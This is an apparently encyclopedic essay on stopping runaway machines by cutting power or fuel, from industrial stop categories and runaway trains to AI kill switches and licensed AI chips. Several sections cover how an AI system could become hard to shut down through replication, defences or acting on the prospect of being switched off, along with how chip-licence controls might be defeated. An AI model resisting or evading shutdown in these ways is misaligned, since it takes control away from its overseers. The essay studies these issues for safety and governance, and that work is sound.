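# Stopping a runaway machine by cutting off its power or fuel

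## The argument that a machine can always be switched off

Every machine needs resources to run. An electric motor needs current, a diesel engine needs fuel and air, and a computer program needs powered hardware. Resource denial, commonly known as pulling the plug, means stopping a machine by withholding electricity, fuel, air, computing hardware, network access, or the credentials (passwords and keys) that let a program into other systems. It is the usual last resort when ordinary controls fail, and people often offer it as a complete answer to worries about dangerous machines, lately about artificial intelligence (AI) in particular.

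Cutting the power or fuel supply is a last resort for stopping a runaway machine, which is one that keeps acting harmfully and no longer responds to its normal controls. A harmful machine that still responds to its stop button is not a runaway, because someone can stop it by pressing the button. The cut-off is the moment the supply ceases, which can be well after someone decides to cut it. Ideally, the machine then reaches a safe state, in which it causes no harm and can remain without further action. An off-switch is any means of stopping a machine on command, whether or not it works by cutting power.

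A table saw shows resource denial working as it should. Suppose the contacts inside the switch have welded together, so the stop button does nothing and the blade keeps turning. The operator pulls the plug from the wall, the motor loses current at once, and friction stops the blade over some seconds. This works even if the operator does not know why the switch failed. The saw cannot detect that someone is about to unplug it. Afterward, nobody has to watch it overnight, and the boards it cut earlier do no further damage.

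### Removing power and stopping

For the saw, removing power and stopping come to nearly the same thing. Machine builders keep the two apart all the same. The distinction appears in IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard that engineers know as IEC 60204-1 (the IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission). It applies to machines that a worker does not hold in the hand while using them, so to a table saw but not to a hand-held circular saw. Schneider Electric, a manufacturer of electrical equipment, describes the three stop categories as follows:

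- Category 0 is the immediate removal of power from the actuators, the parts that move the machine. Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 is a controlled stop. The actuators keep their power until the machine has stopped, and lose it only then.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine stops, so that the motor can brake or lower a load gradually, which it can't do without power. Control Design, a trade publication for machine builders, gives the example of a cold mill, which holds metal sheet under high tension. In a category 1 stop, the mill lowers the tension along a set ramp. Just cutting the power would leave the sheet under tension, and it might break. Abruptly stopping heavy machinery that is running at speed can also injure people or wreck the machine. For a fire, Control Design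 recommends cutting the power at once (category 0) and getting everybody out. Category 2 suits a machine whose hydraulic oil has to keep circulating while it stands still, but Control Design does not accept it as an emergency stop.

No category is right for every machine, so the builder has to choose one by assessing the particular machine's risks. The IEC lists emergency stop devices and emergency switching-off devices under separate headings. Another standard, ISO 13850, deals only with the emergency stop. According to Schneider Electric, it specifies the functional requirements and design principles for the emergency stop function, which the law often requires manufacturers to provide.

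### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea of controlling intelligent machines through their power supply is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1951) raised it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. The talk mainly defended the view that digital computers can reasonably be described as brains. Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments only as a passing example of how people might keep such machines subservient, and he did not discuss whether it would work.

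In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the popular assumption that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. His first reason was that people act slowly, so "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". Even a machine no more intelligent than its operators can finish a task before they understand what it is doing, and by then their criticism is useless. He compared them to a driver who sees a wall but reacts only after the car has hit it.

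Wiener was just as concerned that the operator might lack the information needed to decide when to stop the machine. People control things by feedback, which means they act, see the result and correct themselves. He compared the loss of this feedback to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be healthy, but the patient cannot stand because the brain no longer receives information about the body's position. Likewise, when a machine processes data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his most useful example, which doesn't depend on speed, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier, although he could have switched the factory off at any time during those months.

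Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. A machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from infrequent malfunctions, puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to show, he said, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. His view did not soften with time. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which he drafted around 1981, he referred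 to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

His position still has defenders. In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, attributes any harm from AI to how people built and deployed it. He blames the recent incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face on a badly engineered sandbox (the closed environment that should have contained the software), not on a runaway AI.

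Samuel's reply has force against fears of a machine rebellion. It has much less against the bottle factory, which produces exactly what its programmer specified, and whose owner finds out too late. Samuel also allowed an exception for malfunction, which is a large part of why people fit off-switches.

### The argument in its strongest form

The best version of the switch-off argument does not depend on whether a machine can be original, the question on which Samuel and Wiener disagreed. In this argument, a machine works only while energy reaches it, however clever its design or software. People control a cable, a valve or an account somewhere between the source and the machine. They can cut the supply there without understanding the machine, and a fault in the machine's own controls cannot prevent this because the cutoff bypasses them. By this reasoning, whoever controls the supply can stop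 the machine, even if it is faster or more intelligent than they are.

The argument is attractive because switching off a machine requires little knowledge of what is wrong with it. A programmer has to foresee bad behaviour to prevent it, and an inspector has to recognise it, but someone at the breaker can cut the power on suspicion alone and look for the cause afterwards.

The argument is common in conversation but rarer in print without conditions attached. In the October 2026 preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki report the common response that "computers are machines and can simply be switched off". They agree that this often works, for instance with a model on known infrastructure. In the forum post *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut recounts a meeting where British Foreign Office officials asked, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?"

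Several specialists defended limited versions of this argument in September 2026, when leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development. An AFP report that ran on 17 September in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) and in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* quotes Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto. He defines a kill switch as "the ability to interrupt the execution of an AI agent's action", an agent being an AI model connected to tools that carries out a sequence of actions with little supervision. He says that whoever deployed the agent can stop it by denying it the computing power it needs. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system wholly under its operator's control, but much more difficult once AI programs have permission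 to act on other software and machines. The Indian Express reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI laboratories have ways to shut their systems down, though he thinks lawmakers may need to make a kill switch mandatory.

In the AFP report, Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS objects to the idea of a single off button. "You can't really just cut off AI like that," he says, because no one person controls all the companies and services involved. His claim is compatible with those of Papernot and Abbass, who are talking about one system with a known operator, whereas he is talking about AI as a whole.

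### Five premises

Even for a single machine with a known owner, the argument as it stands shows only that a machine without power or fuel will eventually stop. The conclusion people want, that they can prevent the harm, depends on five premises, most of which usually go unstated.

1. The supply can be cut. People must be able to find and reach every source that the machine draws on, and the device that interrupts the supply must itself work.
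2. The machine stops before the harm is done. The time to harm runs from the start of the fault until nobody can prevent the harm any longer. Into that interval have to fit noticing the fault, deciding to act, bringing about the cut-off, and the run-down time, which is the time the machine takes to stop functioning once its supply has gone.
3. The machine is safe without power. Losing its supply must bring it to its safe state. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if its design ensures this for a loss of power or signal. The sheet in the cold mill, still under tension after the power has gone, is a small example of the opposite.
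4. Its effects end with it. Whatever the machine has set going must not carry on after it has stopped. Wiener's factory owner can switch off the production line, but he still has the bottles.
5. The machine does not act on the prospect of the cut. A saw behaves the same whether or not someone is about to unplug it. A system that plans ahead might not, a possibility that researchers have modelled in what they call the off-switch game.

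The table saw meets all five premises, so the argument seems obvious to anyone with a similar machine in mind. But a machine can meet some of the premises and not others. One might have a single accessible cable but do its damage in a millisecond. Another might leave hours for a decision but become more dangerous when the power goes off. If even one premise is false, cutting the supply is no longer guaranteed to work, though it may still be worth doing because a late stop can limit the damage. The following sections cover each premise in turn.

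### Similar lists by recent writers

Other writers have reached much the same conditions by asking what makes a system hard to shut down. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut identifies six such properties and coins the word "un-unpluggability" for the result. Sourbut stresses that enough of any one property can produce it.

Rapidity means that a system becomes powerful before anyone can react. Imperceptibility means that people notice too late that the system is gaining power or heading for a harmful result. Sourbut treats the two as closely linked, since foresight and quick reactions can each make up for a lack of the other. Robustness comes from ordinary good engineering. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and they plan explicitly for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. The precautions that keep a service running through an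 accident therefore also keep it running through a deliberate power cut.

The other three properties are dependence, defence and expansionism. If people rely on a system, unplugging it damages things they value, so they have a reason to resist. Defence includes weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and legal protection, which a system may use or hold in reserve as a deterrent. Expansionism covers growth and replication, and software is easy to copy. Sourbut expects dependence to matter soonest for AI, with emotional dependence perhaps mattering as much as economic dependence. Sourbut thinks faster shutdown mechanisms for data centres would help only a little, at best, against rapidity, and that it is more reliable to avoid building systems that people cannot unplug.

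Sienicki and Sienicki start from the argument itself and state what it assumes: that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process in which it takes part, which may run through several organisations and through people who have already acted on the output. They also write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

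C_int = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

In the formula, L is the ability to locate the process, O is the ability to observe its behaviour, A is effective authority to intervene, I is the ability to isolate or interrupt components, D is the dependence of important functions on the system, and B is independent fallback capacity. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify f or offer the result as a measurement. The formula is a checklist in mathematical notation, and neither it nor Sourbut's list is evidence that a particular machine fails on any point.

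The correspondence with the five premises is close but not exact:

| Premise | *Can't we just unplug it?* | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|
| The supply can be cut | Robustness, expansionism | Activity spread over many machines and organisations |
| The machine stops before the harm is done | Rapidity, imperceptibility | Late or unreliable detection |
| It is safe without power | Dependence | Essential services that rely on the system |
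| Its effects end with it | Partly under expansionism | Outputs that people or other systems have already acted on |
| It does not act on the prospect of the cut | Defence; incentives set aside as a separate question | Not among the stated assumptions |

Dependence fits the third premise only if "safe" is read broadly. A computer without power may be harmless in itself while the hospital that relied on it is in trouble. Both works also raise the question of who is entitled to decide to switch the machine off, which none of the five premises covers. Sourbut asks who the "we" is in "can we just unplug it?", and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down and still find it hard to do, because it no longer has a workable alternative.

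## Whether the supply can be cut at all

A table saw has one power supply, and the operator can reach it. Some machines have several supplies and switch to another when one fails. Others draw power or fuel from their surroundings, so there may be no cable to disconnect or valve to close.

When a machine has several supplies, part of the difficulty in stopping it is identifying them all. A laptop runs on its battery after someone pulls the plug, and data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when mains power fails. Anyone who has a complete list of the sources and access to all of them can still shut the machine down, but the list may be incomplete. For example, when a utility disconnects a house with rooftop solar panels, daylight can keep the wiring from the panels live, and a firefighter who trusts the main switch may get a shock.

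Access is harder when the sources belong to different people, which was Poibeau's objection to a single off button for AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutting down an AI system relatively straightforward, technically, if it is confined to data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could do it if the system has spread widely to personal computers. The measures they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, which would also cut off everyone else on the same lines.

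### Diesel engines that find another fuel

A petrol engine needs a spark, so turning off the ignition normally stops it. A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the injected fuel, so it needs no spark plugs. Traditional diesel engines don't restrict the air, and a governor controls their speed by varying the amount of fuel.

This arrangement fails if flammable vapour drifts to the air intake. The engine draws in the vapour with the air, compression ignites it in the cylinders, and the engine speeds up. The governor cuts back the diesel, eventually to nothing, but it cannot control the vapour. As the engine speeds up, it draws in more air and vapour each second, which speeds it up further. Turning the key at this point only shuts off the diesel, which the engine no longer needs. The runaway ends when the vapour runs out, the engine breaks, or someone blocks the air.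 Before then, flame or sparks may escape through the intake or exhaust and ignite the vapour outside.

An engine can also run away on its own lubricating oil. Worn turbocharger seals, worn piston rings or an overfilled sump let oil mist into the intake air, and the oil burns much as diesel does. This second fuel supply is inside the engine, which may run until it has burned enough of its oil to seize.

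Either way, the engine still needs oxygen. An air-intake shut-off valve, which is a flap or sliding gate in the intake duct, can starve the engine of air within seconds. Without one, a mechanic may hold a board over the intake or empty a carbon dioxide extinguisher into it, but has to stand beside an engine that could fly apart. Resource denial therefore works on a runaway diesel if people cut off its air and have fitted the means to do so beforehand.

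An engine seems to have run away like this at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), operators starting up a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through relief valves into a drum with a vent stack, filled both, and shot out of the top in a geyser that witnesses estimated was about 20 feet high. As the liquid fell, it broke into droplets and evaporated, and a cloud of vapour spread across the site.

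A diesel pickup truck was idling about 25 feet from the drum. Several witnesses saw or heard its engine over-revving when the cloud reached it. Two saw the truck catch fire shortly before the explosion, and one saw it backfire and throw sparks that ignited the cloud. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The CSB calls the truck the most likely ignition point but does not rule out that other sources also lit the cloud.

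Operators did cut off one fuel supply that afternoon. Control-system data show that the valve feeding gas to the unit's furnace closed five seconds before the explosion. But the truck's extra fuel was already in the air around it, and operators could not remove it by closing a valve from the control room.

Some regulators require a way to cut off an engine's air. The US federal rule for diesel engines on offshore drilling rigs, 30 CFR 250.405, requires each engine to have an air-intake device that shuts it down in a runaway. The device must be automatic unless someone continuously attends the engine, in which case a remote manual control is enough. The rule would not have covered a pickup truck in a refinery. It also exempts some rig engines, including those that drive firewater pumps and emergency generators and those that supply air to divers. The regulator evidently considers an unwanted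 stop of these engines worse than a small risk of runaway.

### A robot that would gather its own fuel

The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) was meant to take fuel from its surroundings deliberately, rather than by accident as the diesel engine does, so that it could carry out long missions without refuelling. Robotic Technology Inc., a small American company, proposed it with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The vehicle would recognise plant matter, pick it up with a robotic arm and feed it into a combustion chamber. Its engine, from Cyclone Power Technologies, burned fuel outside the cylinders and could therefore use almost anything that burns. Robotic Technology estimated that 150 pounds of vegetation would take the robot about 100 miles.

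In July 2009 the companies announced that they had completed the first stage of a test version of EATR's engine system. Press reports had by then described EATR as a robot that ate corpses, and the companies replied that it would run on twigs, grass clippings and wood chips. No public record shows a finished vehicle that found, gathered and burned its own fuel. The project is therefore evidence of what a military sponsor was willing to pay to explore, but it provides little evidence of how such a machine would behave.

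Had the foraging machine worked, nobody could have stopped it by withholding fuel, short of clearing the vegetation for miles around. But it would still have needed air for its engine, a working arm and cameras, and the ability to move. Someone who can reach such a machine can still block its air intake or a wheel.

### Mines whose batteries run out

If people can't expect to reach a machine later, they can build it so that its power or fuel runs out. Landmines are the oldest case with a legal standard. A mechanical mine has no supply to cut off because the pressure of a foot sets off the fuze, and it may stay dangerous for decades. A mine with an electronic fuze needs current to fire, and its battery will go flat.

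Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1996, makes use of this. It defines self-deactivation as "automatically rendering a munition inoperable by means of the irreversible exhaustion of a component", for example a battery, that is essential to the munition's operation. Self-destruction is a separate requirement, under which a built-in or attached mechanism destroys the mine. For anti-personnel mines that forces deliver by artillery, rocket or aircraft, the Technical Annex sets two limits:

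- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must have self-deactivation as a backup, so that with both mechanisms together no more than one activated mine in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120. If the self-destruction mechanism leaves the full 1,000, the backup must work in at least 990 of them, or 99%.

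Until its battery dies or it destroys itself, the mine can kill anyone who steps on it, even after a ceasefire. Setting the limit in advance means no one has to find each mine and cut its supply, but it provides no way to stop the mine sooner. A deminer cannot tell from the outside that a battery is flat, so people still have to treat the mine as live. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines for its member states, whether or not the mines deactivate themselves.

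### AI chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers want AI chips to stop working when their permission to run expires, much as a machine stops when its battery runs out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drew attention to the idea with *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. Where the rules require a licence, the module would block the chip unless its licence was up to date. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The first aim was to make smuggled chips useless, and the modules might later be used to enforce agreements on training large AI models.

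A chip that needs a licence to run stops unless someone keeps renewing the licence, an arrangement known as a dead man's switch. Nobody has to find the chip to stop it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that an ordinary switch would not work because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

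The most detailed account of the procedure is an earlier design by the same researcher. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. It works as follows:

1. The owner applies to the regulator, giving the identity numbers of the chips.
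2. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file for each chip. The file states which chip it is for, how many clock cycles the chip may run, and a licence number. The regulator signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, checks that the licence is for this chip, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice.
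4. The chip adds the permitted cycles to a meter and counts down as it works.
5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it has none, it refuses to compute.

The length of the licence determines how long a stop can take. Suppose the regulator decides to stop a chip just after granting a licence for N cycles, when the owner also has k unused licences in store. If the chip runs at f cycles per second, it can go on computing for at most

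T = (k + 1) × N / f

Petrie gives an example licence of 10^15 cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a chip would use it up in about 7.7 days. With three spare licences, it could run for almost 31 days. These figures count only the time the chip is running. The example licence has no expiry date, so an owner can save the spares and use them months later. A mine's battery, by contrast, goes flat whether or not anyone steps on the mine. To discourage hoarding, the regulator could demand proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before issuing more.

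Shorter licences allow a faster stop but make ordinary use more fragile, because lawful users also lose the use of their chips if the connection to the regulator fails for longer than the licence lasts. In a later design, Petrie therefore recommends a validity of, for example, several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. That may be good enough against a smuggler, but a licence with days left on it gives no protection against software that does its damage in an hour. Someone would have to cut the chip's electricity instead.

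An owner might also try to defeat the mechanism, and in the firmware version a single successful attack could bypass it. The later design would spread thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which would perform an essential operation, such as routing data, only with a licence. Each circuit would generate a random number and accept only a signed reply to that number, so an old reply could not be reused. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the calculations they carry out. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's H100 chip.

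*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chip licences as temporary passwords for a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip either shuts down or continues at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity might spoil a large training run, but it would not stop a program that needs little computing power.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to stop anyone from training models with more than a set amount of computation. The figures they mention include an initial ceiling of 10^25 operations. Its tools would include licences, built-in limits on computation, a registry of chips and export controls. They say the scheme needs technical controls, tracking and legal force together, and do not claim that the political will for it exists.

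Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of hardware-enabled controls as low, which on their scale means that not even working prototypes exist. They rate the readiness of data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, as high. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Even then, chips without it would remain in use for years.

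### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects building kill switches into its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (GPUs are the chips most AI runs on). He argued that adding them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). His post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, notes that the company's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Anyone who gained control of a switch in such chips could do a great deal of harm.

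Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether the H20, a chip it sells there, contained a back door. That is a reason to read the post with some caution, though it does not make the security argument wrong.

Supporters of licences had already answered part of Reber's objection. CNAS maintains that licences require no secret monitoring or back doors, because the owner knows about the licence, much as a buyer of commercial software knows about a product key. It would apply them mainly to data-centre chips, which leaves out much of the equipment on Nvidia's list. Reber mainly objects to controls that disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge or consent, which are somewhat different from what CNAS proposed.

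Much also depends on the design. CNAS (2024) points to the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, a hardware module that deters theft and blocks unauthorised software while protecting users' privacy. The example shows that restrictions in hardware can improve security, but an iPhone does not need an outside regulator to keep renewing its permission to work.

In remarks reproduced by CNAS (2024), Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS proposal, compared hard-coded limits to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests. The comparison supports verification better than an off-switch, because a seismometer detects a test but doesn't prevent it.

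The objection is most persuasive about signing keys, and the advocates largely agree. Petrie notes that an attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch would no longer work, while one who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them. The proposed defences are to require several independent parties to sign together, to give different batches of chips different keys, and to keep encrypted backups in different places. These reduce the danger, but a chip that needs no licence does not have this weakness. The case for licences therefore depends on judging uncontrolled chips to be the greater risk, which is more a judgement about AI than about chip design.

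The dispute in the US Congress has so far been over a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act. Introduced in May 2025, it would require a way to verify where chips are. Security specialists cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* say that location checks need not compromise a chip's integrity or its owner's confidentiality. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed the bill in March 2026 as untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing.

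In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tool for verifying chips' location and identity, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Neither that tool's location check nor the Chip Security Act would disable a chip found in the wrong place. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its operating licence before going online.

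## Whether the machine stops before the harm is done

People who can cut the supply may still do it too late, as when a chip has days left on its licence.

The second premise of the switch-off argument is that the machine stops in time. This is true if

detection time + decision time + time to operate the cut-off + run-down time < time to harm

Both sides count from the start of the fault, and operating the cut-off includes getting to it.

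One long delay is enough to let the harm happen before the machine stops. In Wiener's bottle factory, nearly all of the delay is in detection. Wiener also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. The boy knows what is wrong and wants the broom to stop, so his delay is in operating the cut-off.

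Engineers in refineries and chemical plants use a similar quantity, the process safety time, which is the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that will follow if no safety function acts. Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling and would burst after ten minutes. The temperature reaches the alarm limit after four minutes. The operator spends three more checking that the thermometer is working, the feed valve takes half a minute to close, and the reaction needs two minutes to die down. The total is nine and a half minutes, so the reactor survives, but it would have burst if the operator had spent another minute checking. A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should finish within half the process safety time.

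The process safety time ends with the burst. The time to harm can be shorter, because some reactions heat themselves once they pass a certain temperature, and closing the feed valve after that no longer prevents the burst.

### Stored energy and run-down

A moving machine keeps going after its power or fuel is cut off, until friction or brakes have removed its kinetic energy. For a vehicle of mass m and speed v, this energy is ½mv². For a flywheel it is ½Iω², where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and I is the moment of inertia, which is larger when more of the mass is far from the axle.

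A solid steel disc with a mass of 1,000 kg and a radius of half a metre, turning 3,000 times a minute, has a moment of inertia of 125 kg m² and stores about 6.2 million joules. If its bearings and the surrounding air remove 5,000 joules a second, it takes about 20 minutes to stop after the motor loses power. In practice it takes longer, because the drag weakens as the disc slows.

A train that brakes steadily stops in time v/a and distance v²/2a, where v is its initial speed and a is its deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 0.5 m/s², it needs 40 seconds and 400 metres. If the driver sees a blocked crossing 460 metres ahead, the spare 60 metres give him three seconds to recognise it and apply the brakes. At twice the speed, the stopping time doubles to 80 seconds and the stopping distance quadruples to 1,600 metres.

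A category 1 stop, in which the motor brakes the machine before the power is cut, can be faster than cutting the power at once. In a nuclear reactor, the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, as the next section explains.

### How machine builders turn delay into distance

If a builder cannot make a machine stop faster, he can keep people farther from it. ISO 13855, an international standard published in a new edition in November 2024, gives the method. It covers safeguards such as the light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening of a press that stops the press when a hand breaks a beam. The standard defines the separation distance, S, as the shortest distance between the safeguard and the danger that keeps anyone from reaching the danger before it has ceased.

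Engineers long knew the formula as S = (K × T) + C. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 version:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- K is the speed at which a person approaches. It is 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm.
- T is the overall response time in seconds, from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine has reached the intended level of safety.
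- DDS is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. According to the trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation, this is the distance that engineers used to call C.
- Z is for supplementary allowances, such as measurement error in the sensor.

With K = 1,600 mm/s and T = 0.3 s, the person covers 480 mm while the machine is stopping, so the curtain must stand at least 480 mm plus DDS and Z from the danger. For a reaching arm, the calculation starts with the higher speed and gives 600 mm. Because that is over 500 mm, the builder may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, but the distance must still be at least 500 mm.

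Rearranged, the formula is the timing inequality again:

T ≤ (S − DDS − Z) / K

The right-hand side is the time a person needs to reach the danger. Each extra tenth of a second in T adds 160 mm to the required distance. If a worn brake raises T from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, that distance grows from 480 to 800 mm. A curtain left at 480 mm then no longer protects anyone, even though it still detects every hand and the press still stops.

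A light curtain triggers the stop without anyone having to decide, so almost all of T is the time the system takes to respond and the machine takes to run down. The calculated distance is only as reliable as the assumed approach speed. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or material that the machine throws out. If the workshop is too small for the calculated distance, the builder has to change the safeguard or the machine.

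### The CSX 8888 runaway

On 15 May 2001 a freight train left a yard near Toledo, Ohio, with nobody on board and its engine at full power. Two of its 47 cars carried molten phenol, a poisonous chemical. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, reconstructed the events in *CSX 8888 Runaway Investigation* (2001), named after the railway company and the locomotive's number.

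The crew was only moving cars within the yard and, as is normal for such work, had not connected the air hoses, so the cars had no working brakes. The engineer saw that he could not stop before a wrongly set track switch. He fully applied the locomotive's own brakes, then tried to add dynamic braking, in which the motors act as generators and slow the train. But he did not finish selecting that mode, so when he moved the throttle to its highest position, he got full power instead of full braking. He climbed down at about 8 mph and reset the switch. By the time he tried to get back on, the train was moving at about 12 mph, and it dragged him some 80 feet before he let go.

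The locomotive had an automatic stop, called the alerter, which applies the brakes and cuts the engine's power if the engineer fails to respond to it for about 40 seconds. Pressure in the locomotive's brake cylinders disables the alerter, presumably because a locomotive with its brakes on is normally stopping anyway. The engineer had braked hard, and so had disabled the only device that could have stopped the train without him. The FRA concludes that the alerter would otherwise have done so.

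The yard staff noticed within minutes that the train was loose, and the police knew by about 12:38 p.m., three minutes after it left. It took longer to find out whether the train was coasting or under power. Hendryx (2002), in *Runaway Train*, an account for *Reader's Digest*, describes how Jon Hosfeld, a CSX trainmaster, and a colleague drove to a crossing to board a train they believed was coasting. When they got there, 12 minutes later, it had already gone through, and Hosfeld realised only then that the engine was pulling.

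According to the Toledo Blade's *Hollywood widens truth gauge in runaway train flick* (2010), CSX first tried to derail the train. Hendryx adds that dispatchers sent it through slow-speed sidings, hoping it would derail away from houses. The train stayed on the track and knocked aside a portable derailing device that workers had set on the rail.

The police then tried to cut off the locomotive's fuel from a distance. In CNN's *Investigation Continues Into Runaway Ohio Train* (2001), Sergeant Tom Gwinn of the Ohio Highway Patrol describes "firing shotgun rounds at a fuel stop safety switch." The engine kept running. The FRA's report does not mention the shots. Someone standing next to a parked locomotive can press such a switch, but this train was passing at up to about 50 mph.

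A second locomotive succeeded in slowing the train. Its crew waited in a siding at Dunkirk until the runaway passed at about 2:05 p.m., chased it in reverse, and coupled to the last car at 51 mph. By Hendryx's account, which is written for suspense, they had about half a minute left before the line ran downhill into Kenton, a town with 25-mph curves and fuel tanks. They braked the train to about 11 mph. Hosfeld, waiting at a crossing south of the town, ran alongside, climbed aboard and shut the throttle at 2:30 p.m., after the train had covered 66 miles. The only injury was a slight one, to the engineer.

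The train was captured 115 minutes after it departed, and the police knew about it for 112 of those minutes. Everyone agreed that it had to stop, and the throttle worked perfectly once someone reached it, so nearly all the delay was in getting to the throttle.

Hitting the fuel switch would not have stopped the train at once either. The cars alone weighed 2,898 US tons (about 2,630 tonnes), and at 51 mph they had some 680 million joules of kinetic energy. By the end of the run, the locomotive's brake shoes had burned away. If drag alone had slowed the train at 0.03 m/s² on level track, a plausible rate for a freight train but not one taken from the investigation, it would have coasted for more than 12 minutes and almost 9 kilometres. It might have gained speed on the slope into Kenton.

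The FRA considered a repetition highly unlikely, because the engineer had to make several serious errors in sequence.

### Starship's delayed break-up

A rocket that goes off course near the ground must be stopped within seconds. Shutting down its engines is often not enough, because it would still fall with its remaining propellant. Many rockets therefore carry a flight termination system to destroy them. Explosive charges tear open the tanks so that the propellants burn in the air instead of on the ground.

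Traditionally, a safety officer sends the command to stop a runaway rocket. Brian Hall of NASA, quoted by O'Callaghan in *Aerospace America*, says an officer takes three to five seconds to decide, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. In August 1998, a Titan IV rocket lost control about 40 seconds after leaving Cape Canaveral, and range staff destroyed it by manual command at 45 seconds.

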